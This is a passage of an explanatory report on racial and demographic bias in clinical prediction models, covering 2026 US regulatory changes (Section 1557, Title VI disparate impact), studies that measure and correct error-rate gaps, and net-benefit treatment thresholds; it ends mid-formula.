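Later guidance seems to draw more on the article's process than on its error rates. *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity*, a 2026 scoping review of published advice, cites the article and three other works for the principle that equity must be a central goal at every stage of development. Marshall Chin later led a larger group on the same subject. *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, by Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, covers how biased algorithms affect racial and ethnic disparities.

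More recently, Runquist addressed hospital executives in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (*JMIR AI*, November 2026). Runquist argues that the people who buy, deploy and monitor AI tools have the most direct influence on whether those tools widen disparities. The four imperatives are to govern before deploying, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work, and make disparities visible. Runquist presents them as a way for leaders to carry out existing frameworks, including that of Rajkomar and colleagues, and not as a new framework.

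Runquist mostly adds practical guidance. The article assigns particular decisions to particular leaders and provides an equity checklist to use before buying a tool, sample contract clauses, and criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a model variable. It also describes a tiered approach for small and safety-net hospitals. Contract clauses matter for equalized odds because a hospital that buys an alert may have no other way to obtain its error rates. A clause could require the vendor to report the true and false positive rates for each group at the threshold the hospital intends to use, along with the number of patients used to calculate each rate.

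The article is a viewpoint, so it does not test whether hospitals that follow the imperatives end up with smaller disparities. Runquist also notes that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients, with gaps for other groups.

Other proposals focus on who should act and on disclosure. *Addressing AI Algorithmic Bias in Health Care*, a viewpoint published in *JAMA* in October 2024, recommends dividing responsibility among health-care facilities, developers and regulators. According to DHInsights, a blueprint from the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, supports mandatory model cards (short documents that record how an algorithm performs in different demographic groups) and quarterly equity reports in plain language. Publishing each group's results would make unequal error rates easier to find but would not require anyone to equalize them.

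### Taking race out of clinical tools

Runquist offers criteria for keeping race in a model. However, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more American medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that take race into account in recent years.

One calculator used in childbirth estimates the chance that a woman who has had a cesarean can give birth vaginally the next time. According to Were and colleagues (2025), its adjustment for race lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women. This discouraged them from attempting labor and made another cesarean more likely. Were and colleagues report a growing number of recommendations to remove race from machine-learning models in health as well.

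The adjustment affected error rates the way a higher threshold for Black and Hispanic women would. Suppose a clinic encourages labor when the estimated chance of success is at least 60%, and the adjustment lowers a Black or Hispanic woman's estimate from 65% to 52%. The clinic then discourages her from attempting labor but encourages a white woman with the same medical history. Among Black and Hispanic women who would have succeeded, the clinic encourages a smaller share, so their true positive rate falls. Removing the adjustment raises that rate, but it also raises their false positive rate, because more women who would not have succeeded clear the threshold.

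However, removing race does not generally produce equalized odds. If a race adjustment raises a group's scores and patients with high scores get help, removing the adjustment will lower that group's true positive rate. The exception is label shift, described earlier, where leaving out group membership equalizes error rates but makes the scores miscalibrated.

The movement only partly conflicts with Rajkomar and colleagues, whose objection to unawareness mainly concerns models with thousands of inputs. Such models can reconstruct much of the information about race from other inputs, while deleting the race term from a formula with a handful of inputs removes most of it. Still, the advice conflicts. The same scoping review that cites Rajkomar and colleagues for equity at every stage also lists a recommendation to use race- and ethnicity-conscious algorithms in countries where health patterns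 differ by race and ethnicity.

### What the rules require in late 2026

All of this guidance is voluntary. Some binding rules cover fairness in clinical models, but none of those described below requires equalized odds. In the United States, a hospital that used race-specific thresholds to achieve it could face legal trouble.

| Rule or proposal | What it asks for | Equal error rates | Group-specific thresholds |
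|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 1557 rule | Reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination | No requirement | Likely to bring a tool under these duties |
| US Title VI regulations | No intentional discrimination by race, color or national origin | No requirement, though a gap can be evidence | Risky if they depend on race |
| US transparency rule for health software | Disclosure, including of fairness testing | No requirement | Silent |
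| EU AI Act | Assessment of risks to fundamental rights, for some users of high-risk systems | No requirement | Unsettled by the assessment duty |
| British proposals | Racial equity in the health service's AI | No legal duty | Unsettled |

### The Section 1557 rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current rule under it in 2024. Section 92.210 of the rule covers "patient care decision support tools".

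The section prohibits a hospital from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools. The hospital has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics. For each such tool, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* adds that the provision is not meant to hinder the use of these tools.

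The section mentions no error rate or statistical test. A hospital could cite either an equalized odds audit or a check of calibration within groups as evidence of reasonable effort, and the same alert may pass one and fail the other.

The duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs, not its results. On a plain reading, it may not cover the length-of-stay model in the second case, because a ZIP code can predict race well but does not measure it. The general prohibition would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem. An alert with a separate threshold for each race does use a variable that measures race, so a hospital that adopted such thresholds to reduce unfairness would probably have to examine them for the risk of discrimination.

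A court vacated part of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. In June 2026 HHS notified health-care organizations of the decision and said the rule's core protections were still in effect. Section 92.210 remained in the regulations in July 2026.

### The transparency rule

A separate federal rule covers the software that hospitals use for health records. According to Health IT Answers' *Trust by Design*, the rule requires disclosure of how developers trained and validated a model and tested it for fairness. More than 96% of hospitals use software certified under the federal program. The office in charge also promotes the principles that decision support should be fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

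A duty to disclose is weaker than a standard. A developer that reports a large gap in sensitivity gives the hospital useful information, but the duty does not oblige either of them to close the gap. *Trust by Design* compares such a disclosure to a nutrition label, which cannot show a hospital how the model will perform on its own patients six months after launch. This limitation is serious for equalized odds because error rates depend on the local mix of patients and the threshold each hospital chooses.

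The rule dates from the Biden administration, when Tradeoffs, a health-policy news organization, described it as an effort to make "black box" AI more transparent. By November 2026, Runquist was assessing how well the four imperatives would hold up as federal requirements narrowed. If vendors have to disclose less, hospitals will depend more on contract clauses and their own audits.

### The end of disparate-impact enforcement

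The biggest change in 2026 came under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal funds. Its regulations used to cover practices with a discriminatory effect (disparate impact) as well as intentional discrimination. Under them, HHS could have argued that an alert was unlawful if it missed twice as many sick Black patients as white patients, even if nobody intended the difference.

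In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directs federal agencies but does not change any statute or court precedent. The Department of Justice rewrote its own regulations first, with a December 10 notice in the Federal Register (2025) that rescinds the parts of its Title VI rules prohibiting unintended disparate impact.

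HHS followed on July 23, 2026, with a final rule that took effect immediately. The department's Office for Civil Rights now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination, but it will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. A gap in error rates is therefore no longer a violation in itself, but it could still be evidence against a hospital, and presumably stronger evidence if the hospital knew about the gap and had no reason to leave it in place.

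Patients cannot bring such cases themselves. The Supreme Court ruled out private lawsuits over disparate impact under Title VI in 2001, so enforcement depended on the agencies, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, concludes that those affected now effectively have no recourse under that law.

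The change applies only to Title VI, and the Section 1557 rule has its own text. But section 92.210 does not specify whether an unintended gap amounts to discrimination "on the basis of" race, and the same HHS office enforces both Title VI and Section 1557. A hospital therefore has little reason to expect that office to treat unequal error rates alone as a violation of Section 1557.

### Are race-specific thresholds lawful?

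The July rule also affects hospitals that want to correct a gap. According to LeadingAge, HHS removed a provision that let recipients of federal funds give special consideration to race to extend a program's benefits to groups it was not adequately serving. A hospital could have cited that provision to defend a lower alert threshold for Black patients. HHS also removed a requirement that recipients take affirmative action to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination.

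HHS said the change was partly a response to organizations making race-based decisions to avoid enforcement. Paula Stannard, director of its Office for Civil Rights, said the department would not pressure hospitals and others "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Setting different thresholds by race to equalize error rates comes close to that description.

In September 2026, HHS announced the office's findings that race-conscious admissions at Duke's medical school violated both Title VI and Section 1557 (HHS, 2026). The case concerns student admissions, not patient care, so it does not settle whether a clinical threshold may depend on race. But it shows that the office treats Section 1557 as a limit on race-conscious decisions as well as a protection for minority patients.

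Post-processing is more open to discrimination complaints than the other methods for reaching equalized odds, because it applies a different rule to each group when a decision is made. In the worked example, the hospital canceled some alerts for patients in group A based on their group and a random draw. If the groups were races, a patient whose alert was canceled could complain of intentional unequal treatment and point to that specific decision.

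Methods that use race only during training are probably legally safer, since every patient faces the same rule. They are not clearly safe, because the developer still adjusts the model using racial statistics, and HHS also objects to "racial balancing." Collecting more data on the patients whom an alert misses, as Rajkomar and colleagues also suggest, carries the least legal risk of these options. It can improve predictions for the group without giving anyone a different threshold.

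Title VI does not cover sex or age, but Section 1557 does. As printed in the eCFR, the 2024 rule bars hospitals from treating people differently by sex in a way that causes more than minimal harm, though the court vacated part of the rule, which may affect that clause. A sex-specific threshold that improved detection in both sexes would be easier to defend under the clause than one that equalized error rates by missing more ill men.

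### Europe, Canada and Britain

The European Union's AI Act requires organizations using certain high-risk AI systems to assess the risks to fundamental rights, including nondiscrimination and access to essential services, as *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) explains. Error rates by group would be natural evidence in such an assessment, but the duty to assess risks does not require organizations to equalize those rates. It also does not settle whether a hospital may set different thresholds for different ethnic groups.

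Canada similarly requires federal agencies to complete a structured questionnaire about an automated decision system before deploying it and to review the answers on a schedule. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* supports both measures but criticizes them for not systematically examining how AI may redistribute resources that affect health. The length-of-stay model did harm by redistributing such resources.

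Britain is still debating what the rules should be. After a national roundtable in July 2026, the NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body, wrote a paper calling for racial equity throughout the health service's AI and for involving patients from diverse communities early. It announced the paper in *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026). Bone (2026), in *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*, reports the Observatory's call for binding requirements. At about the same time, a national commission on the regulation of AI in health care published recommendations for a future regulatory framework. Neither the paper nor the recommendations have legal force, so any requirement to test or equalize error rates would have to come from the government or a regulator.

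## What happens when clinical models are tested and corrected for it?

Researchers who measure clinical models' error rates by group have found gaps ranging from under 3 percentage points to more than 50. Many have also tried to close the gaps. In some experiments, predictions became worse for nearly every group of patients, while in others the gaps shrank with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Gaps in image models

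In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues drew attention to underdiagnosis by chest X-ray models, where a model labels a sick patient as healthy. According to *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, such models underdiagnose women, Black patients and medically underserved patients, and most of all people who belong to more than one of these groups. The models therefore have lower true positive rates for these patients.

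A later study, *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), compares board-certified radiologists with a vision-language model, which learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports and needs no separate label for each disease. On 666 X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, the model's underdiagnosis gaps were much larger than the radiologists', especially between white men and Black women. A model could have such gaps because a disease is harder to see in some patients, but if radiologists reading the same images have smaller gaps, the model is probably failing to use information that the images contain.

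For one abnormality, a widened outline of the heart and central chest, the study reports a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the comparison between white men and Black women. A sample of 666 images is too small to produce such a value directly. The value presumably comes from resampling the same images many times, so it is weak evidence that the gap would be as large in other patients.

Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, found that ordinary training can widen the gaps between groups. They further trained eight existing vision-language models on images of skin lesions. The AUROC rose for all eight, but in seven the largest gap in true positive rates between groups defined by age and sex also grew.

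They saw a more extreme case in a model that detects glaucoma, a cause of blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. After the extra training, the share of cases it caught among white women aged 60 or under fell from 80% to 17%. It also missed 44% of cases among non-white men over 60, about half the 83% it missed among the younger white women. The share of patients with glaucoma ranged from 27% to 77% across groups, so the model may have learned to treat youth as a sign of health.

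### Gaps in predicting who stays in treatment

In a recent audit of opioid addiction treatment, Wang and colleagues used data on 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes in the United States that ended between 2015 and 2019. They trained four types of model and compared error rates by race, ethnicity, age and sex. The racial comparison includes only Black and white patients because many other groups were small.

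| Prediction and groups compared | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving early: Black and white patients | 25–30 points | 22–25 points |
| Staying over 180 days: Black and white patients | 13–15 points | 20–24 points |
| Staying over 180 days: older and younger patients | 33–46 points | 42–57 points |
| Either prediction: women and men | Under 3 points | Under 3 points |

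In each of the first three rows, both rates were higher for the first group named. The most accurate model used boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. The gaps and ratios in the paper imply that this model wrongly flagged about 57% of Black patients who did not leave early, compared with 30% of white patients. Among those who did leave early, it flagged about 79% of Black patients and 56% of white patients.

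The base rates differ much less than the error rates. About 60% of Black patients' episodes ended in early departure, compared with 53% of white patients' episodes. The gaps in error rates are probably larger because the models predict poorly, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69. A weak model gives most patients a risk close to the average, which here is near 50%. If the threshold is also near 50%, a small difference in predicted risk between groups puts many more members of one group above it.

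Wang and colleagues describe the models as overestimating Black patients' chance of leaving early. A higher false positive rate does not establish this, because a calibrated score also produces more false positives in a group with a higher base rate. It is also unclear which group the errors harm. If counselors call flagged patients to offer help, the boosted-tree model would miss 44% of the white patients who leave early, but only 21% of the Black patients who do. If staff come to see flagged patients as unreliable, the false positives would harm Black patients more.

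Leaving the protected attributes out of the models barely changed overall accuracy and did not remove the gaps. The researchers repeated the analysis on records from 2020 to 2023 and found similar patterns.

### How often do developers report such gaps?

Such audits are not yet routine. Wang and colleagues found that researchers had given little attention to how earlier models of opioid treatment performed in different groups. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) write in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* that software for finding stigmatizing language in medical notes has rarely been tested for differences in false positives and false negatives between groups. The scoping review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* lists inadequate reporting standards among the barriers to clinical machine learning.

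Sometimes the data make an audit impossible. Zhang, Dunn and colleagues considered ten public image datasets for skin disease and glaucoma and could use only three. The others lacked the necessary patient information or had too few images in some groups. One large skin dataset, for example, records skin type but not age or sex.

Even when developers publish results by group, they may give only the AUROC, as with the sepsis and deterioration scores described earlier.

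### Penalties on hospital predictions

Pfohl and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of how correction affects clinical predictions, covering 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute across three databases.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospital records | 198,644 | Death in hospital; stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 9 |
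| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Sex, age | 4 |
| MIMIC-III intensive-care records | 26,170 | Death in intensive care; death in hospital; intensive-care stay over 3 days; over 7 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 12 |

For each of the 25 combinations, the researchers first trained a neural network without any fairness requirement, then trained it again with a penalty for differences in scores between groups. They tested six penalties, two each for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, at ten strengths each from 0.001 to 10, for a total of 1,500 penalized settings.

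The uncorrected models already differed between groups. These are the results for the model that predicted readmission at Stanford:

| Group | Readmitted within 30 days | AUROC | Average overestimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.7 points |
| Black | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.7 points |
| Hispanic | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.2 points |
| Other | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.6 points |
| White | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.2 points |

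The model ranked patients by readmission risk much less accurately among Black patients than among patients in the "Other" group. Because its AUROCs differed, it could not satisfy equalized odds at every shared threshold. Calibration differed little between the groups. The model overestimated risk by at most 0.7 percentage points on average, which is still about an eighth of the actual readmission rate among Black patients.

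The low AUROC for Black patients is less certain than the paper's error ranges suggest. Stanford's records included 7,813 Black patients, and the researchers held out a random tenth of all patients for testing, so the figure of 0.66 depends on about 45 Black patients who were readmitted. By a standard approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.75, which includes the figure for white patients. The paper's error ranges do not include this uncertainty because they come from retraining the model ten times and testing it on the same patients each time.

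When the researchers strengthened the penalties for equalized odds or equal opportunity, performance fell steadily within every group, with few exceptions. The models ranked patients less accurately, and their scores generally became less well calibrated. In some cases, differences in calibration between groups also appeared.

The penalties did not always reduce the differences they targeted. For readmission at Stanford, the strongest equal opportunity penalty increased the difference between women's and men's scores from 0.0056 to 0.0069 on the paper's measure. With age as the attribute, the same kind of penalty nearly eliminated differences in average scores between age groups, but the AUROC fell sharply in every group, and scores that hardly distinguish between patients cannot differ much between groups.

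A penalty for demographic parity raised the readmission model's AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The change is small relative to the uncertainty from so few readmissions, but it suggests that a penalty does not necessarily harm every group.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off. A method that limits the gap, such as the reduction described earlier, might achieve the same equality with less damage. They also kept the network settings that worked best without a penalty, which gave the uncorrected models an advantage. They advise using fairness measures for auditing only when developers can relate them to the effects of the care that a prediction triggers. They add that developers may sometimes have to conclude that a hospital should not use an algorithm at all.

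### Corrections that seem cheaper

Wang and colleagues tried three corrections on their opioid treatment models: reweighting the training data, a reduction, and separate thresholds for each group. For the boosted-tree model of early departure, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients fell from 27 points to 3 with reweighting, 4 with the reduction, and 1 with separate thresholds. The true positive rates also became nearly equal, so the corrected model came close to equalized odds for these two groups.

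These gains often came from raising error rates for one group, and sometimes for both. Separate thresholds reduced false positives among Black patients but increased them among white patients. For the neural network, separate thresholds still left a 20-point gap in false positive rates for early departure. The researchers suggest this was because the network's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the thresholds. This explanation seems incomplete, because Hardt and colleagues' method can equalize error rates even for yes/no predictions if it is allowed to change some of them at random.

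Some smaller studies report better results. *Mitigating Sex Bias in Audio Data-driven COPD and COVID-19 Breathing Pattern Detection* (2024) describes a model that detects lung disease from breathing sounds. After correction, the share of cases it missed fell from 12.0% to 4.2% in women and from 7.8% to 4.6% in men. The equalized odds difference fell from 8.9 to 2.5 points. The original difference was about twice the gap between women and men in missed cases, so the larger gap was probably in false positives.

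Xue and colleagues corrected a model that detects stigmatizing language in notes about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients. Setting a separate threshold for these patients' notes reduced the gap in false positive rates from 15.8 to 6.7 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 83%. But the study had only 754 notes, and its accuracy figures suggest a test set of about 151. Such a set would contain fewer than 30 non-stigmatizing notes about gender-expansive patients, so reclassifying two or three of them could produce the whole improvement.

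### Screening for COVID-19

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) used much more data in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*. They trained a model on records from Oxford's hospitals to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They used adversarial training to reduce differences between ethnic groups.

They measured fairness by the standard deviation of each error rate across ethnic groups, which would be zero under equalized odds. Among later patients at Oxford, the correction reduced the spread in true positive rates from 3.9 to 2.2 percentage points, but the spread in false positive rates only from 5.7 to 5.4. The AUROC rose slightly at Oxford and fell by no more than 0.01 at any of the three other hospital trusts where they tested the model.

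The same team tried reinforcement learning in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning with deep reinforcement learning* (2023). The model received a reward for each correct classification and a penalty for each wrong one, and the researchers adjusted the rewards to reduce differences between ethnic groups. They trained the model at Oxford and compared it with an ordinary neural network at the other three trusts.

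| | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in true positive rates, ordinary network | 6.6 points | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Spread in true positive rates, reinforcement learning | 4.7 points | 5.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Specificity, ordinary network | 63% | 67% | 80% |
| Specificity, reinforcement learning | 51% | 57% | 69% |

The spread in true positive rates fell at all three trusts. The spread in false positive rates fell at Birmingham and Bedfordshire but rose at Portsmouth, from 2.8 to 3.7 points. Specificity was 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with the ordinary network, or roughly 90 to 120 more false alarms per 1,000 patients without COVID-19. Those patients might face unnecessary isolation or delays in an emergency department. Sensitivity was about the same at Portsmouth and Birmingham and 6.5 points higher at Bedfordshire.

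Most of this loss of specificity came from reinforcement learning itself. The reinforcement-learning model without the fairness adjustment had almost the same specificity at Portsmouth and lower specificity at the other two trusts. But a hospital choosing a screening tool could also choose the ordinary network, so the comparison with that network matters more to it than the comparison with the unadjusted model.

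### The training method reported in August 2026

Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (August 2026) presented a new training method as evidence that fairness need not reduce accuracy. The method comes from the study by Zhang, Dunn and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. In their tests on skin lesions, the largest gap in true positive rates between six groups defined by age and sex fell from 50 to 26 percentage points, while the AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97.

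To measure the model's confidence on each training image, the researchers subtract its score for the most likely wrong diagnosis from its score for the correct one. They then penalize differences between groups in the distribution of this margin. The trained model can diagnose patients without using their age, sex or race. The penalty pools sick and healthy patients, so eliminating these differences would equalize overall accuracy between groups but not necessarily either error rate.

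The paper's counts of missed skin cancers show how much the result depends on a few patients:

| Group | Cancers in the test set | Missed with ordinary training | Missed with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 40 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Women 41–60 | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Women over 60 | 67 | 12 | 9 |
| Men up to 40 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Men 41–60 | 66 | 10 | 9 |
| Men over 60 | 170 | 28 | 21 |
| All groups | 379 | 64 | 46 |

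The model missed fewer cancers in every group, which is encouraging. But the largest gap in true positive rates, calculated from these counts, fell from 28 to 20 points, while the headline figures show a fall from 50 to 26. The headline figures are averages over three training runs, which may explain part of the difference. Detecting one more cancer among the youngest men would have reduced the remaining gap from 20 points to 10. The researchers had required at least 100 images in each group, but the true positive rate is calculated only from the images that show cancer.

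Simpler methods did almost as well. Reweighting the training data also gave an AUROC of 0.97 and reduced the gap to 28 points, and a form of adversarial training reduced it to 27. The new method did better on a measure that combines the differences between groups in both error rates, but its improvement over ordinary training was not statistically significant on that measure (p = 0.06).

The gains in glaucoma detection were smaller. The largest gap in true positive rates fell from 41 to 31 percentage points, and the largest gap in false positive rates fell from 22 to 19. The AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.71 for ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance. An older fairness method, applied to age, sex and race one after another, widened the gap in true positive rates to 66 points and lowered the AUROC to 0.67.

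### Why do the studies disagree?

The results are easier to reconcile when the tasks, methods and measures are set side by side.

| | Pfohl and colleagues | COVID-19 adversarial study | Zhang, Dunn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Hospital records and insurance claims | Blood tests and vital signs | Skin and eye images |
| AUROC before correction | 0.66–0.80 by group for readmission at Stanford | About 0.87 overall at Oxford | 0.94 for skin, 0.71 for eyes |
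| Strength of the correction | Ten strengths, all reported | One tuned model | One strength, chosen on validation data |
| Main fairness measure | Differences between whole score distributions | Spread in error rates at one threshold | Largest gap in true positive rates |
| Main performance measures | Within each group | All patients together | Overall and within each group |

The results differ partly because the studies corrected their models to different degrees. Pfohl and colleagues increased the penalties until they dominated training, so their results include settings that no hospital would choose. The COVID-19 researchers chose a single tuned model, which removed only part of the original spread in error rates across groups. A small correction can have little effect on a model's performance even if a complete one would reduce it substantially.

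Pfohl and colleagues also used a stricter criterion. Their penalties push the groups toward equal score distributions, and therefore equal error rates at every threshold, while the other studies measured error rates at only one. A model can have equal error rates at one threshold while its scores still reflect real differences in risk.

How the researchers measured the loss of performance also matters. In the COVID-19 study, about three quarters of the patients at Oxford were white, so the overall AUROC mostly reflects performance in white patients and could stay level while predictions for a small ethnic group became worse. Pfohl and colleagues measured performance within each group, so they would have detected such a loss.

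The result of correcting a gap probably depends most on its cause. The new training method raised the skin model's AUROC for women up to 40, the worst-off group, from 0.84 to 0.97. With ordinary training, the model had ranked these women much less accurately than it could have. When a gap comes mainly from different base rates and a weak score, as it may in the opioid study, there is less room for this kind of improvement, and the developer has to equalize error rates largely by trading one kind of error for another.

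These studies do not show that equalized odds always greatly reduces a model's performance, or that it usually has no such effect. A developer can learn more about a particular model by first trying to improve predictions for the group with the worst results, then measuring how much any remaining correction reduces performance for each group. The comparison should include a well-tuned ordinary model and a simple method such as reweighting.

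### Do corrections survive a move to another hospital?

In the adversarial COVID-19 study, Yang and colleagues corrected the model using Oxford's records, then measured the spread in error rates across ethnic groups at Oxford and at the three other trusts.

| Trust | Patients tested | Spread in true positive rates, before and after | Spread in false positive rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
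| Oxford | 22,857 | 3.87 → 2.24 points | 5.74 → 5.39 points |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 4.90 → 4.80 points | 3.61 → 3.61 points |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 9.85 → 9.75 points | 5.10 → 3.87 points |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 9.64 → 9.54 points | 10.39 → 9.70 points |

Yang and colleagues describe equalized odds as demonstrably improved overall, but the improvement in true positive rates was negligible outside Oxford. The spread in these rates fell by 1.6 points at Oxford and by only 0.1 points at each of the other trusts. Changes in false positive rates were less consistent, with the largest improvement at Birmingham.

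The threshold, which the researchers had set to detect 90% of COVID-19 cases, did not transfer well either. In the four test groups, the models detected between 84% and 87% of cases, and specificity ranged from 63% to 82%. The researchers suggest that each hospital could set its own threshold. A hospital that also wanted to equalize error rates would then have to recheck them in each group.

Small groups make the results from Bedfordshire especially uncertain. All but about 150 of its patients had their ethnicity recorded as white. If COVID-19 was equally common in every group, about 19 of those 150 had it. The adversarial model's spread in true positive rates at Bedfordshire is 9.5 points in the earlier paper and below 0.1 points in the team's later paper on reinforcement learning. The two papers use similar patients but separately trained models. With so few cases, decisions about how to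 train the model or group patients can greatly change the measured result.

When Yang and colleagues combined records from all four trusts and trained the model to reduce differences between hospitals, the spread in true positive rates across the trusts fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.905 to 0.902. Every trust in this test had also contributed training data, so the result does not show how the model would perform at a new hospital.

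Bias may be harder to correct in models that use medical images. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* notes that neural networks can detect a patient's self-reported race in images where human experts cannot, and that researchers have identified at least 29 sources of bias in medical imaging. Some of these sources could plausibly vary with a hospital's equipment and procedures, so a correction fitted to one hospital's images might not work on another's.

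Corrections to image models can also fail on data from the same source as the training data. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022) tests several ways to reduce bias in X-ray models, including adversarial training and changing the weights of a finished network. Neither of these two methods removed the bias between ethnic groups on the MIMIC-CXR dataset, which supplied both the training and test images. A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore needs to measure both error rates on its own patients before relying on the correction.

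## Does satisfying it lead to better treatment decisions?

When a hospital closes a gap in error rates, it changes which patients it treats. Whether the new decisions are better depends on how much treatment helps patients who would otherwise have the outcome, and how much it harms those who would not. Equalized odds does not account for this benefit or harm. An older theory of treatment decisions in medicine does, and the two often lead to different decisions.

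### How benefit and harm set a threshold

Take a patient whose risk is r. Treatment brings an expected benefit of r times the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and an expected harm of (1 − r) times the harm of treating someone who is well. The two are equal when the risk reaches the threshold

t = harm ÷ (benefit + harm) = 1 ÷ (1 + benefit/harm).

Treatment does more good than harm on average above this threshold, and more harm than good below it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the formula to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, whose *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) also covers when to order another test before deciding.

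*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as performing an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 20%. Doctors can also set the threshold by deciding how many procedures they would accept to find one cancer. In an example from *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a doctor would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy.

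For a preventive drug, the threshold is the risk of serious harm from the drug divided by the share of events it prevents. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. The drug is worth taking for people whose risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's own values to the formula. The threshold doubles for somebody who considers the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack.

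None of these formulas includes the patient's group, which matters only if the benefit or harm of treatment differs between groups or if group membership helps to estimate the patient's risk. When benefit and harm are the same for everyone, the best threshold is also the same for everyone.

### Net benefit

Net benefit turns this reasoning into a score for a whole set of decisions. With a base rate of p,

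net benefit = TPR × p − FPR × (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The first term is the share of all patients who are ill and treated. The second is the share who are well and treated, multiplied by an exchange rate between false and true positives. At a threshold of 20%, the exchange rate is 0.25, so four false positives cancel out one true positive. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven ill patients in every 100 patients with no false positives.

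In the earlier example, patients have a risk of either 5% or 30%, and the treatment threshold is 20%. The best rule that satisfies equalized odds has a true positive rate of 72.7% and a false positive rate of 42.4%. Under this rule, 32% of group A's low-risk patients receive treatment, and 19% of group B's high-risk patients do not.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A, one threshold | Group A, equalized odds | Group B, one threshold | Group B, equalized odds |
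|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients treated | 60 | 73 | 180 | 145 |
| Well patients treated | 140 | 382 | 420 | 339 |
| Net benefit (true positives) | 25 | −23 | 75 | 61 |

Both groups are worse off. In group A, the hospital treats 13 more ill patients but also 242 more well ones, and the result is worse than treating nobody. In group B, it treats 81 fewer well patients but misses 35 more ill ones.

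A correction loses little if it changes decisions only for patients close to the treatment threshold, and more if it reaches patients far from it. Treating a patient at risk r adds (r − t) ÷ (1 − t) to the total, where t is the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, this is +0.125 for a patient at 30% risk and −0.19 for one at 5%. For a patient at 18%, it is only −0.025, because the expected benefit of treatment nearly offsets the expected harm.

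### Comparing benefit between groups

Net benefit has a weakness as a measure of fairness. It is zero in every group if nobody gets treatment, although that policy is worse for the group with more illness. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this by starting from the share of patients who are well:

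subgroup net benefit = (1 − p) + λ × net benefit.

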